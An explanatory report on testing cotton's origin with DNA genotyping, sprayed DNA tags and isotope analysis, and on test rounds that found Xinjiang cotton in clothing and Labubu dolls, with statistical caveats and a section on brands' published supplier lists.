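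Negm and Sanad (2016), of Egypt's Cotton Research Institute, presented a species test for fibre, yarn, fabric and finished clothes. They say it can also recognise blends, but they give no error rates. A related test, for genetically modified cotton, cannot detect modified cotton mixed into other fibre, according to Standards Australia's summary of ISO 5354-1, the international standard for extracting DNA from cotton.

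Genotyping alone cannot locate a field, because a variety has the same DNA wherever a farmer plants it. KQED reported on Pima grown in California, and *Rapid and Efficient DNA Extraction Protocol from Peruvian Native Cotton* lists Pima among Peru's commercial varieties. A species test on "Egyptian" sheets can show that they are upland cotton, but Pima from either place would pass. The test is even less useful for checking a "no Xinjiang cotton" claim, because farmers in Xinjiang, Texas and India all grow mainly upland cotton.

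A cotton's variety can show where it was grown if that variety grows in only one place. In *APDN Advances Cotton Genomics-based Methodology for Authenticity and Provenance* (2021), Applied DNA announced a marker for Giza 94, the most widely planted Egyptian variety. The marker was present in every sample with an Egyptian isotope signature and absent from the samples that isotope testing had shown to be from elsewhere. The company concluded that genotyping can "definitively" establish geographic origin.

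That conclusion holds only as long as nobody plants Giza 94 outside Egypt, because the plant would have the same DNA there. Cotton without the marker could still be Egyptian, since Egypt also produces other varieties, such as Giza 96. The company also used isotope results to decide which samples were Egyptian, so any mistakes in those results would carry over to the marker. The announcement does not give the number of samples.

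### The Egyptian-cotton sheets of 2016

Suppliers can profit by charging for premium cotton and using a cheaper fibre. On 19 August 2016, the American retailer Target (2016) announced that Welspun, an Indian manufacturer, had for about two years used non-Egyptian cotton in sheets labelled as Egyptian. The mislabelling affected 750,000 sheets and pillowcases, according to the consumer website Top Class Actions. Target withdrew the remaining stock, offered refunds and began ending its relationship with Welspun.

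Walmart then reviewed Welspun's cotton certification records (Fortune, 2016), and Bed Bath & Beyond ordered an external audit (Fortune, *Bed Bath & Beyond Is the Latest to Question This Company's Egyptian Cotton*, 2016). Fortune reported that Walmart offered refunds too in September, because Welspun could not assure it that the sheets were entirely Egyptian cotton.

Applied DNA later cited the affair when it announced its Giza 94 marker, but Target's statement credited only "an extensive investigation" and did not mention a laboratory test. The known checks at Walmart and Bed Bath & Beyond were of records and suppliers. A species test would have exposed the sheets if Welspun had used upland cotton but not if it had used Pima, and Target did not name the cotton it found. A tester would also have had to pick Welspun's sheets, because several manufacturers supplied the same line and only Welspun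 had made the substitution.

### Tagging cotton and finding the tag

Applied DNA's tag is a stretch of DNA about 200 base pairs long, according to *Tracking Cotton with DNA, from Dirt to Shirt* (2018), an article from the Fashion Institute of Technology in New York. The company had by then tagged 200 million pounds of cotton, about 90,000 tonnes. For Californian Pima, KQED reported, pressurised drums turn a mixture of DNA and water into a fog that settles on the fibre. *Unlocking the potential of DNA-based tagging* (Kuzdraliński, Miśkiewicz and colleagues, 2023) describes how Haelixa, a Swiss competitor, encloses its DNA in silica capsules about 100 nanometres across. *Cotton Traceability from Source to Retail using DNA-based Technology* (Mikutis, 2021), a poster by Haelixa's chief technology officer, gives the dose in parts per billion.

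To look for the tag, a laboratory takes a sample of yarn or cloth, extracts any DNA and runs a polymerase chain reaction (PCR). It adds primers, short pieces of DNA that match the two ends of the tag. Heat separates the tag's two strands, the primers attach as the mixture cools, and an enzyme copies the stretch between them. Each cycle can at most double the number of copies, so that after n cycles

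N = N₀ × 2ⁿ

where N₀ is the number at the start. Thirty cycles can turn one molecule into about a billion. Quantitative PCR also records how many cycles the copies need to reach a detectable level. A sample with half as much tag needs one more cycle, and a sample with a tenth as much needs about 3.3 more.

Finding a tag is good evidence that at least some of the fibre passed through the place where the tag was applied. It does not show where the cotton grew. Only the gin's records can show that, because the laboratory would also find the tag on bought-in cotton that the gin had sprayed by mistake. Finding a tag does not rule out blending either, since a yarn that is half tagged Pima and half untagged upland cotton still contains plenty of tag. Kuzdraliński and colleagues also warn that PCR's high sensitivity can lead to contamination and false positives. Tagged dust from an earlier batch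 in the same machine might be enough to cause one.

A test may find no tag because somebody swapped the cotton, the gin sprayed the tag unevenly, or the mill destroyed it. Dye in the cloth can also block PCR. A laboratory can check for this by looking for the cotton's own DNA in the same sample, and ISO 5354-1 specifies cotton markers to use as such controls. If the test detects the cotton's DNA but not the tag, failed PCR is a less likely explanation.

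Testing cotton at several stages helps show where a swap happened. The Indian textile company Himatsingka has its tagged Pima checked at three points, the first after baling for shipment, according to GearJunkie.

### Bleach, dye and a fading signal

Mills treat cotton harshly. *Non-Cellulosic Polysaccharides from Cotton Fibre Are Differently Impacted by Textile Processing* reports that, before dyeing, one Belgian company washed the fabric for 20 minutes at 60°C, treated it for 15 minutes at 100°C with caustic soda and hydrogen peroxide, and then treated it with stronger caustic soda.

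Independent measurements of how much tag survives such treatment are scarce. *Markers and signatures methods on textile materials* (Mauter, Kern and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed survey, repeats a manufacturer's assurance that its tags easily survive every stage, but also says that researchers have not studied textile markers enough. In the FIT test, students sprayed Applied DNA's tag on denim, and it survived acid and stone washes. The result appeared in the magazine of a textile chemists' association. However, Applied DNA did the laboratory work, and the students seem to have tagged finished denim, in which case the test did not cover spinning or dyeing.

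Haelixa has tested its tag through more of the supply chain. In a United Nations project, the company tagged Giza 96 lint in Egypt and then checked samples of the lint, yarn and fabric, as *Haelixa Makes Egyptian Cotton Product Traceable under UNECE Project* reports. Denim is harder to trace this way because bleaching and dyeing can make some physical markers unreadable if the mill applied them early, according to Circle Economy Foundation's *Haelixa*.

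Forensic science offers an indirect comparison. In *Effect of Some Cleaning Products on Blood DNA Retrieval from Cloth*, Thabet, Ghandour and Salama put blood on cotton, let it dry and shook the cloth in cleaning products for ten minutes. They could still amplify DNA from every sample, but the amount recovered depended heavily on the treatment. Compared with untreated cloth, it was 86 per cent after household chlorine bleach, 72 per cent after plain water and 43 per cent after an oxygen-based stain remover. Blood is not a sprayed tag, and ten minutes in a bottle is much gentler than a bleaching bath, so these figures are a poor guide to how much of a tag would survive in a mill.

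This makes a weak signal hard to interpret. Compared with freshly tagged cotton, the amount of tag in a sample is roughly

measured share = share of tagged fibre × share of tag that survived

Suppose that a tag behaved like the DNA in the blood experiment. Pure tagged cotton treated with the stain remover would keep 43 per cent of its tag. A blend of half tagged and half untagged cotton would start with half as much tag and keep 86 per cent of it after treatment with chlorine bleach, which also leaves 43 per cent of the amount in untreated pure cotton. The laboratory would get the same reading from the pure cotton and the blend.

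Telling tag loss apart from added cotton requires a separate estimate of how much of the tag survives, for example from a batch of pure tagged cotton that has gone through the same mill and treatments. A species test can help if the added cotton is upland, but not if it is also Pima.

Counterfeiters could also copy a tag. In *Hybridization-encoded DNA tags with paper-based readout for anti-forgery raw material tracking*, Li, Crown and colleagues (2025) forged an existing type of tag with ordinary PCR. They did not need to know the tag's sequence, because they could attach known pieces of DNA to its ends and use primers that match those pieces. A forger could dilute the copies and spray them on other cotton.

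The researchers designed a tag that stores its code in which DNA strands are paired and which are single. Copying the tag by PCR requires heat, which separates the pairs, and five minutes at 95°C scrambled all five tags they tested. This protection against copying is useful for wine corks, one of the objects in the study, but bleaching cotton in a bath at 100°C would presumably scramble the code too.

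### Why Applied DNA added isotopes

Genotyping identifies the plant, a tag follows the fibre from the gin onwards, and isotopes carry information about the place. Suppose a brand claims that its yarn is pure Californian Pima, tagged at the gin. The three tests would catch different kinds of fraud or error:

| What happened | Species test | Tag test | Isotope test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mill swapped in untagged upland cotton | Fails | Tag missing | Fails if the growing areas differ enough |
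| The mill swapped in Peruvian Pima | Passes | Tag missing | Fails if the growing areas differ enough |
| The mill blended in some Peruvian Pima | Passes | Tag found, perhaps weaker | May pass if the share is small |
| The gin tagged Peruvian Pima as Californian | Passes | Tag found | Fails if the growing areas differ enough |

In December 2021, nine days after the Giza 94 announcement, Applied DNA signed a memorandum of understanding with Isotech, a Stratum Reservoir laboratory that had mainly used isotope analysis in the oil and gas industry. According to *APDN, Isotech MoU to Leverage Isotopic Analysis for Cotton Authenticity* (2021), Isotech's analysis would serve as a "confirmatory assay" for genotyping. The two companies also planned to keep building a global database of cotton, yarn and fabric from known sources.

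Applied DNA needed the help because its Giza 94 marker covered a single variety. The announcement lists the company's "unknown ability to identify and commercialize large numbers of cotton geographic biomarkers" among the business risks. Isotope testing also works on untagged cotton. This matters for a brand worried about Xinjiang, since a supplier hiding the origin of its cotton has no reason to tag it. The two companies later used isotopes in a study of 822 products on sale.

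### The Pakistan pilot

The same two companies won work on the Global Trace Protocol, a US government project to trace goods made with child or forced labour. The U.S. Department of Labor (2021) awarded $4 million to the consultancy ELEVATE, now part of the assurance company LRQA, for pilots covering cotton in Pakistan and cobalt in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The project's budget later reached $4.6 million, according to LRQA's *The Pakistan cotton supply chain mapping report* (2025).

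LRQA published a report on the first run of the cotton pilot in June 2024. That September, Applied DNA announced that it had won a subcontract for isotope testing in a competitive tender (Textile World, *Applied DNA Selected By LRQA For Isotopic Testing Pilot Project In Pakistan*, 2024). Applied DNA planned to work with Isotech on samples from farms, gins and manufacturing units (TexSpace Today, *LRQA partners with CertainT® for cotton traceability pilot in Pakistan*).

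Pakistani mills import cotton, particularly from the United States, when they need higher quality or when the local harvest is short. An isotope test might show whether yarn sold as Pakistani is made from cotton grown in Pakistan.

Child labour is harder to trace because it varies within Pakistan. LRQA cites a survey in Punjab, one of the two main cotton provinces, which found that the share of children who worked ranged from 5.1 to 35.5 per cent across districts. To link a bale to a high-risk district, a laboratory would have to distinguish its cotton from that of neighbouring areas, which mostly draw on the same river system. Even then, the result would not show who picked the cotton. Most Pakistani cotton farms are smaller than five hectares, and the authorities do not inspect farms for child or forced labour.

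Neither LRQA nor Applied DNA appears to have published isotope results from the pilot. The pilot's second run took place in 2024–25, and Applied DNA stopped accepting samples for isotope testing in March 2025, according to the company's notice to its textile customers. Pakistan may continue the work itself. A draft national cotton policy includes a laboratory that would use DNA and isotopes to test where cotton grew, the news agency INP reports.

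## Tests of clothing on sale and at the border

The Pakistan pilot set out to follow cotton forwards from the farm. Reporters, customs officers and testing companies have started at the other end, with goods that they bought from retailers or took from shipments. Five such rounds of tests, reported between 2022 and 2026, all found cotton that matched Xinjiang's:

| Items | Who arranged the tests | How they chose the items | Items matching Xinjiang |
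|---|---|---|---|
| Clothes from five German brands, 2022 | Reporters for the broadcaster NDR | Leads from shipping records, plus other clothes | At least one per brand, no total given |
| Shein clothes, 2022 | Bloomberg News | From a search for "cotton" on Shein's US website | 5 of 6 |
| Imported clothes and shoes, December 2022 to May 2023 | US customs | Not disclosed | 13 of 86 (15%) |
| Goods on sale, February 2023 to March 2024 | Applied DNA and Stratum Reservoir | Purchases from unnamed retailers | 19% of 822 |
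| Labubu dolls, late 2025 | The New York Times | Dolls listed as containing cotton | 16 of 20 |

Testers who target suspicious goods should find more Xinjiang cotton than testers who pick at random. Nobody has shown that any of these rounds used a random sample of everything on sale, so the percentages describe the items tested rather than the market.

### Clothes and dolls that reporters bought

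In May 2022 STRG_F, an investigative programme of the German public broadcaster NDR, reported on clothes from Adidas, Puma, Hugo Boss, Jack Wolfskin and Tom Tailor. *The business with bloody cotton* (zenith, 2022), the reporters' own account, explains how they chose what to test. They spent weeks searching databases of bills of lading (the documents carriers issue for cargo) for links between Chinese textile manufacturers and German companies. A Hugo Boss blouse came from a Chinese manufacturer that others had linked to forced labour. A Vietnamese company belonging to a Chinese group had shipped an Adidas T-shirt. The Indonesian company that sewed a Jack Wolfskin shirt bought large quantities of fabric from China, some of it from another manufacturer with alleged links to forced labour. The reporters ordered these clothes and 22 other items, and sent several packages to Agroisolab, the German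 laboratory that Oritain has since moved to acquire.

Agroisolab first needed cotton from Xinjiang for comparison. A friend of an anthropologist advising the reporters bought some in Kashgar, in southern Xinjiang, and it reached Berlin hidden inside a carpet. A source in Hong Kong supplied more, with documents showing that it came from a regiment of the Bingtuan, a paramilitary organisation that administers parts of Xinjiang. The samples resembled one another and differed clearly from cotton from Turkey, India and other parts of China. This result is encouraging, but a few samples are limited evidence about a region that covers almost a sixth of China.

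Using the method on finished clothes was also new. Hochschule Niederrhein's *Textil Tracker* describes a 12-month preliminary study that tested this use, starting in April 2021 with €104,630 from the German environmental foundation DBU. By November the scientists were satisfied that they could detect origin in processed clothing. They left a full origin database to a later project, so the reporters had their clothes tested before it existed.

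Agroisolab found apparent Xinjiang cotton in products from all five brands. Some of the clothes came from factories in Vietnam or Indonesia, according to ECCHR's *Adidas, Hugo Boss, Puma and Co* (2022). ECCHR, a human rights organisation in Berlin, is not neutral, since it had filed a criminal complaint against the heads of several German textile companies the year before. But the finding fits trade figures on Chinese fabric shipped to sewing factories elsewhere in Asia.

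The zenith article does not give the number of positive and negative items for each brand. Even those numbers would not show how common Xinjiang cotton was in Adidas or Puma clothing, because the reporters started with suspicious suppliers. The tests are more useful for checking a brand's claim that none of its products contain Xinjiang cotton, since one correctly identified T-shirt would disprove it.

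Two of the brands did make such a claim, and both stood by it. Adidas replied that it sourced cotton only from other countries. Puma said that its information, traceability and controls showed that "no cotton from Xinjiang is used in our products". Hugo Boss said it did not tolerate forced labour in its supply chains, but would not comment on whether it could rule out Xinjiang cotton. Jack Wolfskin called forced labour unacceptable and said its suppliers knew they had to provide supply-chain data and certificates. Tom Tailor did not answer.

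Agroisolab also tested clothes from Shein, the Chinese online retailer, for Bloomberg News. *Shein’s Cotton Tied to Chinese Region Accused of Forced Labor* (Prasso, 2022) describes two batches, which Bloomberg ordered in March and July 2022. A search for "cotton" on Shein's US website returned about 60,000 items, and the article does not explain how the reporters chose six of them.

The laboratory compared the clothes with two samples from Xinjiang. One was fabric that Bloomberg had obtained from an unnamed American clothing company with operations in China, and the other was a sample the laboratory already had. Trousers and a blouse from the first batch matched both samples with only slight variations. Shorts and a dress from the second batch varied a little more but were within the range that Agroisolab treats as very likely to indicate Xinjiang origin. A sweatshirt was probably a blend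 of Xinjiang cotton and another fabric, and a T-shirt that looked like cotton was polyester.

Agroisolab ruled out several other origins with more than 95 per cent probability, including India, Egypt, Australia, the United States and the Chinese province of Shandong. Prasso does not mention Uzbekistan or Tajikistan, whose cotton should be among the hardest to tell from Xinjiang's. However, Shein had built its business on suppliers in southern China, and most Chinese cotton comes from Xinjiang, so a Xinjiang origin was quite likely even before the tests. This makes the laboratory's conclusion easier to believe than it would be for a shirt from Turkey.

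Shein did not dispute the results or say whether it used Xinjiang cotton. It said it took steps to comply with local laws and had hired Oritain to test its products. Bloomberg had earlier asked Oritain to test Shein's clothes, but Oritain declined because of a conflict of interest. Neither company would discuss what Oritain had found for Shein. Prasso suggests that Shein had reason to keep quiet, because admitting that it used Xinjiang cotton could drive away customers and denying it could anger the Chinese government.

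The Labubu tests produced the strongest public reaction. Labubus are furry toy monsters sold by the Chinese company Pop Mart, and some wear cotton clothes. By October 2026 the dolls had become the focus of an American debate about forced labour and the limits of import controls, according to IANS's *US lawmakers escalate pressure on DHS over Xinjiang-linked forced‑labour imports* (2026).

Campaign for Uyghurs, a non-profit campaign group in Washington, commissioned the first test in June 2025. Testrigin Technology Center in Taiwan examined a Labubu doll and reported that it contained cotton from Xinjiang. According to a press release (Campaign for Uyghurs, 2026), the group had received evidence from anonymous sources, filed an allegation with US customs in August and then worked closely with The New York Times. It wants the United States to ban Pop Mart's products.

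New York Times reporters bought 20 Labubu dolls late in 2025 and had independent experts examine them (*Some Labubu dolls contain cotton banned by US law on forced labour*, April 2026). The experts identified Xinjiang cotton in clothing from 16 of the dolls, mostly in the T-shirts. Those 16 came from Amazon, eBay, Shein, AliExpress, Pop Mart itself and other sellers. Counterfeit Labubus are common, but the reporters confirmed that each doll was genuine using its QR code. They traced the 16 dolls, with the help of tags and boxes, to three contractor-run factories in south-eastern China.

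The experts asked the Times not to name them because the subject was sensitive. That may be reasonable, but it means outsiders can't check the experts' reference cotton or error rates, or whether they used the same data as Testrigin. If both tests relied on the same reference samples, the second would be a weaker confirmation of the first.

The Times also bought only dolls listed as containing cotton. Pop Mart says that only a small percentage of its dolls have cotton clothing, so the result cannot mean that 80 per cent of all Labubus contain Xinjiang cotton. The dolls that tested positive came from two product lines, Fall in the Wild and Flip With Me.

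Even for cotton-clad Labubus, 20 is a small sample. A 95 per cent confidence interval indicates which true shares are reasonably compatible with a count, assuming that the buyers drew the dolls at random and that the test made no mistakes. The Wilson interval suits small samples better than the simplest textbook formula. With p as the positive share (0.8), n as the number of dolls (20) and z as 1.96, the interval is

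(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n) = (0.896 ± 0.200) / 1.192

or about 58 to 92 per cent. So more than half of such dolls would contain Xinjiang cotton even at the lower end.

The real uncertainty is wider, because the dolls may not be independent. A factory can cut many doll-sized T-shirts from a single roll of cloth. If the 20 dolls' clothes came from only five rolls, four of them with Xinjiang cotton, the sample would in effect be four out of five. The interval would then be 38 to 96 per cent. The five rolls are hypothetical, but the Times traced its 16 positive dolls to only three factories.

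Pop Mart promised to investigate its supply chains and did not claim that the test was wrong. It said it held itself and its suppliers to "the highest standards". It was also working on replacing cotton with other materials in products for the American market.

Some politicians made claims that the evidence did not support. In the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026), John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chairman, warned parents that forced labourers were making the toys. The tests examined the origin of the cotton in the dolls' clothes and did not show who had picked it or how the toy factories treated their workers. The separate allegations about one of the three factories, in Jiangxi province, came from interviews with workers by the non-profit China Labor Watch.

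### What customs officers found

The US customs results became public through a Freedom of Information Act request by Reuters, which reported them in *US Customs finds garments made with banned Chinese cotton* (2023). They cover clothes and shoes that officers collected on 22 December 2022, 11 April 2023 and 23 May 2023. Thirteen of the 86 tests, or 15 per cent, were "consistent" with Xinjiang. The items included jeans, boxer shorts and baby clothes, and one that tested positive was a "Mickey T-shirt" of cotton and polyester.

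In May, 10 of 37 items (27 per cent) tested positive, which leaves 3 of 49 (6 per cent) for December and April together. If all the batches had had the same underlying rate, the chance of ten or more of the 13 positives falling in May would have been less than 1 per cent. Perhaps more Xinjiang cotton was arriving by May, or perhaps officers had become better at picking suspicious goods. Customs did not immediately answer when Reuters asked how it had chosen the garments.

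The agency's other statements suggest that it did not choose the 86 items at random. It told Reuters in June 2023 that it gave priority to "the highest-risk goods". Eric Choy, the official responsible for enforcing trade law, said that individual ports could request a test if they received an allegation or suspected a link to Xinjiang. If officers chose the items in this way, a higher share probably tested positive than would have among all cotton imports. The 15 per cent rate is uncertain even for similar goods chosen in the same way, with a 95 per cent interval of 9 to 24 per cent.

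The sample probably also missed a large part of the trade. Prasso reports that parcels worth less than $800 could then enter the country without the usual customs reporting, and that about 2.7 million arrived every day. Most of Shein's American orders came this way, so customs officers would have had little reason to include them in their batches.

No company responded to the findings, because customs had blacked out the brand names before releasing the documents. A named brand could have checked its purchase records or asked for a second test. Laura Murphy, a professor of human rights at Sheffield Hallam University, told Reuters that the amount of Xinjiang cotton entering the country should be zero and that "anything above zero percent should be a real warning". That is a fair reading of the law, which sets no minimum amount, but a laboratory that makes occasional mistakes will report some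 Xinjiang cotton even if no shipment contains any.

Customs had almost certainly tested cotton before December 2022, because its records show that it has paid Oritain more than $1.3 million since 2020. The agency used outside laboratories, but it blacked out the name of the one that analysed these three batches. It later planned to open its own laboratories in Savannah, Los Angeles and New York around October 2024, according to the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Customs does not appear to have published results for any batch before December 2022 or after May 2023, so the effect of the import ban on the positive rate is unknown.

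Officials have been cautious about relying on tests. Choy called isotope testing "not a silver bullet" and explained that a sample of yarn does not necessarily represent the clothes in the shipment, since the factory may have used other yarn. An importer therefore cannot get detained goods released with a laboratory report alone. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's summary of a later guide, customs encourages importers to test early as one part of their checks, but warns that relying entirely on isotope tests is neither feasible nor effective. The agency lacks the capacity to test all imports itself.

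### The survey of 822 products

The largest sample comes from Applied DNA and Stratum Reservoir, two companies that sell such tests. They collected 822 products containing cotton between February 2023 and March 2024, and Stratum Reservoir ran the isotope tests. About 19 per cent of the products, or roughly 156, showed evidence of Xinjiang cotton.

McLymore (2024) reports in *Banned Chinese cotton found in 19% of US and global retailers' merchandise* that the samples came from large shops and online retailers in the United States and elsewhere, which the two testing companies declined to name. As a result, no retailer could reply, and nobody outside the two companies can buy the same products and repeat the tests. The 822 samples included yarn and fabric as well as clothes, shoes and cotton swabs. Applied DNA's vice president of textile sales, MeiLin Wan, told the trade publication Fashion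 Dive that Xinjiang cotton was present in "virtually every category". Without the number of samples in each category, a reader cannot tell whether shirts were more likely to test positive than swabs.

Applied DNA Sciences' *CertainT Market Insight 2023-2024 Report*, which carries the name of the company's own product, recommends greater use of DNA tags, genotyping and isotope tests from American laboratories. A company that sells tests benefits from an alarming result. The result may still be right, and the sample is almost ten times as large as the customs sample. But the report would be more convincing if it described a sampling plan that the companies had fixed before they started buying.

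Fashion Dive notes that 19 per cent is higher than the customs figure. The difference could be due to chance, since the customs interval runs from 9 to 24 per cent. It is also hard to interpret because customs may have targeted suspicious goods and tested only clothes and shoes.

Of the positive samples that claimed a single origin, 57 per cent were labelled as containing only US cotton. This is the survey's most quoted figure. Fashion Dive reports it correctly, but McLymore and the trade publication Just Style both give it as a share of all positive samples. It would represent about 89 products if all 156 positive samples had claimed a single origin, and about 44 if only half had.

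The 57 per cent figure is also not the share of products labelled as American cotton that contained cotton from Xinjiang. Calculating that share requires knowing how many of the 822 products had that label. If 57 per cent of all the single-origin products in the sample claimed US cotton, those products tested positive at the same rate as the other single-origin products. Just Style lists the next most common claims among the positives as Brazil (12 per cent), parts of China outside Xinjiang (11 per cent) and Australia (9 per cent).

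The survey also classified 66 per cent of the positives as blends of Xinjiang and other cotton, and 34 per cent as pure Xinjiang cotton. Of the blends, 42 per cent reportedly contained Brazilian cotton and 40 per cent American. These details are less certain than the headline figure, because different mixtures can have the same isotope values. In a client report from the same period, Stratum Reservoir based its conclusions only on carbon, hydrogen and oxygen isotopes. The laboratory may have started from the origin on the label and asked whether adding Xinjiang cotton would explain the measurements. If the label was also wrong about the rest of the cotton, the estimated mixture would be wrong.

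### How test errors change the percentages

An observed rate of 19 per cent is the true rate only if the test makes no mistakes, or if its mistakes happen to cancel out. A test's sensitivity is the share of products with Xinjiang cotton that it flags. Its specificity is the share of products without Xinjiang cotton that it clears. Positives consist of correctly flagged products and false alarms:

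observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Neither company has published the sensitivity or specificity of the test for finished goods, so the values below are only illustrations. Both columns assume a sensitivity of 90 per cent:

| | Specificity 95% | Specificity 85% |
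|---|---|---|
| True rate | about 16% | about 5% |
| Products that really contain Xinjiang cotton | 135 | 44 |
| Correct positives | 122 | 39 |
| False positives | 34 | 117 |

A specificity of 85 per cent would make three quarters of the positives wrong, because most of the 822 products contain no Xinjiang cotton and even a modest error rate among them produces many false positives. At a specificity of 81 per cent, false positives alone would account for the whole 19 per cent that tested positive. Sensitivity matters much less. Lowering it from 90 to 80 per cent, with specificity at 95 per cent, would raise the estimated true rate only from about 16 to 19 per cent.

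The same correction reduces the customs figure from 15 to about 12 per cent if specificity is 95 per cent, and to almost nothing if it is 85 per cent. A laboratory that wrongly flagged 15 per cent of clean garments should have produced about seven false positives among the 49 items from December and April, even if none contained Xinjiang cotton. There were only three positives in total, and at that error rate a result that low would occur about one time in twenty. The specificity of the laboratory that customs used was therefore probably above 85 per cent, provided that the same one tested all the batches. Stratum Reservoir's specificity could be higher or lower.

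Occasional errors of this kind cannot explain the Labubu result, because a test with 85 per cent specificity would produce an average of three false positives in 20 clean dolls, not 16. A systematic error could still explain it if, for example, the experts' reference database led them to mistake another region's cotton for Xinjiang's, or a dye shifted the isotope values of one fabric. Every doll dressed in the affected fabric would then fail, and testing more dolls dressed from the same roll would repeat the error.

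### A false statement, ignorance or a laboratory error

Suppose a shirt labelled as American cotton tests positive for cotton from Xinjiang. Someone in the supply chain may have lied about the cotton's origin, or a supplier may have passed on a false claim in good faith. It is also possible that the laboratory is wrong and the label is right. Each possibility calls for a different response from the brand: replacing the supplier, improving its records or ordering a second test.

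Sellers have a commercial motive to misstate where cotton comes from, because the claimed origin can affect whether a product qualifies for a lower US tariff. The survey's pure Xinjiang samples are the most suspicious, because a spinner who sells yarn as American without having put any American cotton into it can hardly have made an innocent mistake about the blend. But the published figures do not show how many of these samples had US-only labels. Even if many did, the false statement could have come from a trader who sold the bales or a fabric mill that switched the yarn, with everyone further down the chain believing it.

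Ignorance is plausible because mills routinely blend cotton. The survey report notes that China buys a lot of American cotton, which may explain why so many blends appeared to contain both American and Xinjiang fibre. A Chinese spinner could show a customer genuine invoices for American bales and not mention the Xinjiang bales blended with them. The spinner would be misleading the customer, but the sewing factory and the brand might repeat the claim in good faith. Robert Antoshak, a partner at the textile consultancy Gherzi, told Just Style that some companies "blatantly disregard" the law while others try to comply and still end up with Xinjiang cotton. He also thought the offending companies knew that blending made it hard for authorities to police origin.

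Puma may not have known the cotton's true origin when it replied to the German reporters. Its reply referred to the information it had gathered, and a brand can gather only what its suppliers provide. It is equally possible that the laboratory made an error and Puma's records were right. The import ban makes no exception for ignorance, so an American importer in the same position could lose the shipment even if it had acted in good faith.

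Laboratories acknowledge that they can be wrong. Stratum Reservoir's *CertainT Isotope Testing Report* (2023), written for the clothing company Bella+Canvas, describes its interpretations as inferences that are "not infallible" and says other scientists may differ on them. It also states that the laboratory does not warrant the origin of any sample. Such disclaimers protect a company against lawsuits and are not evidence of poor work, but they are more cautious than a headline about banned cotton.

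None of the published rounds of testing clearly split its samples between two laboratories with separate reference cotton, which would have been the best check for laboratory error. Agroisolab tested clothing from both the German brands and Shein, so a fault in its Xinjiang reference samples could have affected both sets of results. The Labubu investigation came closest, with a first test in Taiwan and a second by the Times's experts, but they tested different dolls.

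If a second laboratory confirms the result, a brand can test the yarn, the fabric and the finished shirt from one order to find where the Xinjiang cotton entered. Wan told Fashion Dive that a company that tests only finished goods "will never know where the problems are". Testing only the yarn isn't enough either because, as Choy had pointed out, the factory may have sewn the shirt from something else.

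Stage-by-stage tests can identify the mill to question, but they cannot show what its managers knew. To find that out, an investigator needs the mill's purchase records and the bale list for the laydown. If the records show Xinjiang bales and the mill told its customer otherwise, it made a false statement. If they show only American bales, the mill may have falsified its records, or a trader may have deceived it.

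Some cases may not have involved a false origin claim. Neither Bloomberg nor the Times quotes a promise by Shein or Pop Mart that their products contained no Xinjiang cotton. According to Campaign for Uyghurs, Pop Mart cut ties with Adidas's Chinese business in 2021 after Adidas pledged to stop using the region's cotton, and accused it in court of having "baselessly smeared Xinjiang". The group takes this as a sign that Pop Mart was willing to work with suppliers that used such cotton, but Pop Mart may not have known what its contractors' fabric contained.

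## Published factory lists, and shipping records that reach further back

An investigator has to know which companies supply one another to find the mill that spun a yarn or the factory that sewed a shirt. Many brands publish lists of their factories, but most of these lists go no further back than the sewing factory. Some governments release records of individual shipments, which researchers have used to trace supply further back, to Chinese textile companies that buy cotton in Xinjiang.

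### What the Transparency Pledge covers

In 2016 nine labour, union and human rights organisations agreed on a minimum standard for supplier lists. A company that joins Clean Clothes Campaign's *The Apparel and Footwear Supply Chain Transparency Pledge* commits to publishing five facts about the sites that make its products:

| Field | What the company publishes |
|---|---|
| Name | The full name of every authorised production unit and processing facility |
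| Address | The address of the site |
| Parent company | The company that owns or controls the sewing factory |
| Products | A broad category: clothing, footwear, home textiles or accessories |
| Workers | One of four size bands, from under 1,000 to over 10,000 |

The company has to publish the list in English, in a searchable format such as a spreadsheet, and update it regularly, for example twice a year. The address helps to tell apart factories with similar names. Naming the parent company gives a union somebody else to approach if the factory's managers refuse to talk. The product field is too broad to separate shirts from trousers.

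Processing facilities are the sites that print, embroider or wash the clothes. The pledge therefore covers the first tier, including subcontractors the brand has authorised, but none of the deep tiers. For the T-shirt from Bangladesh, a complete list would contain the sewing factory and the printing workshop but not the fabric mill, the spinner or the gin, so a brand can fully meet the standard without knowing where its cotton grew.

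### How many brands publish

The coalition wrote to 72 companies, 23 of which already published some information about their factories. Human Rights Watch (2017), one of the coalition's nine organisations, reported that 17 of the 72 had committed by April 2017 to meeting the full standard by the end of that year. Eleven of those 17 were already publishing some information when the coalition wrote to them. Another five companies fell just short of the standard, 18 published or would soon publish at least the names and addresses of their sewing factories, and seven were taking smaller steps, such as naming factories without street addresses. The remaining 25 did not reply or made no commitment.

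Human Rights Watch's *Fashion's Next Trend* (2019) re-examined the same 72 companies. By November 2019, 22 met the standard or had committed to it, 29 more published at least names and street addresses, and 18 still published nothing. Two others named their factories but gave only the country, and one had promised to do the same in 2020. Counting promises, the number of companies publishing at least names and addresses had risen from 40 to 51.

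All of this disclosure was voluntary, which limited its reach. When the German Partnership for Sustainable Textiles, an industry initiative, asked 75 of its member companies whether they would publish supply-chain information, 62 answered and only 17 were willing. In 2019 the Fair Labor Association, an American body with more than 50 brands and retailers among its affiliates, required them to publish lists that meet the pledge's standard in a machine-readable format by 31 March 2022. Its board can revoke the affiliation of a company that keeps refusing. The UK's Ethical Trading Initiative later made first-tier disclosure a condition of membership by the end of 2024, according to texfash's *Over 400 Companies to Share Supply Chain Data Soon* (2024).

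Disclosure falls sharply further back in the supply chain. Fashion Revolution's *Fashion Transparency Index 2020* (2020), an annual review of large brands by a campaign group, gives the share that published each kind of list:

| Year | Brands reviewed | First-tier factories | Processing facilities | Raw material suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 100 | 32% | 14% | 0% |
| 2018 | 150 | 37% | 18% | 1% |
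| 2019 | 200 | 35% | 19% | 5% |
| 2020 | 250 | 40% | 24% | 7% |

TexData reports that the share of brands publishing a first-tier factory list reached 52 per cent in the 2023 edition of the index, which covered 250 brands. Year-to-year changes are hard to interpret because the index kept adding brands. Between 2018 and 2019, for example, the share fell by two percentage points while the number of brands with a first-tier list rose from 55 to 70.

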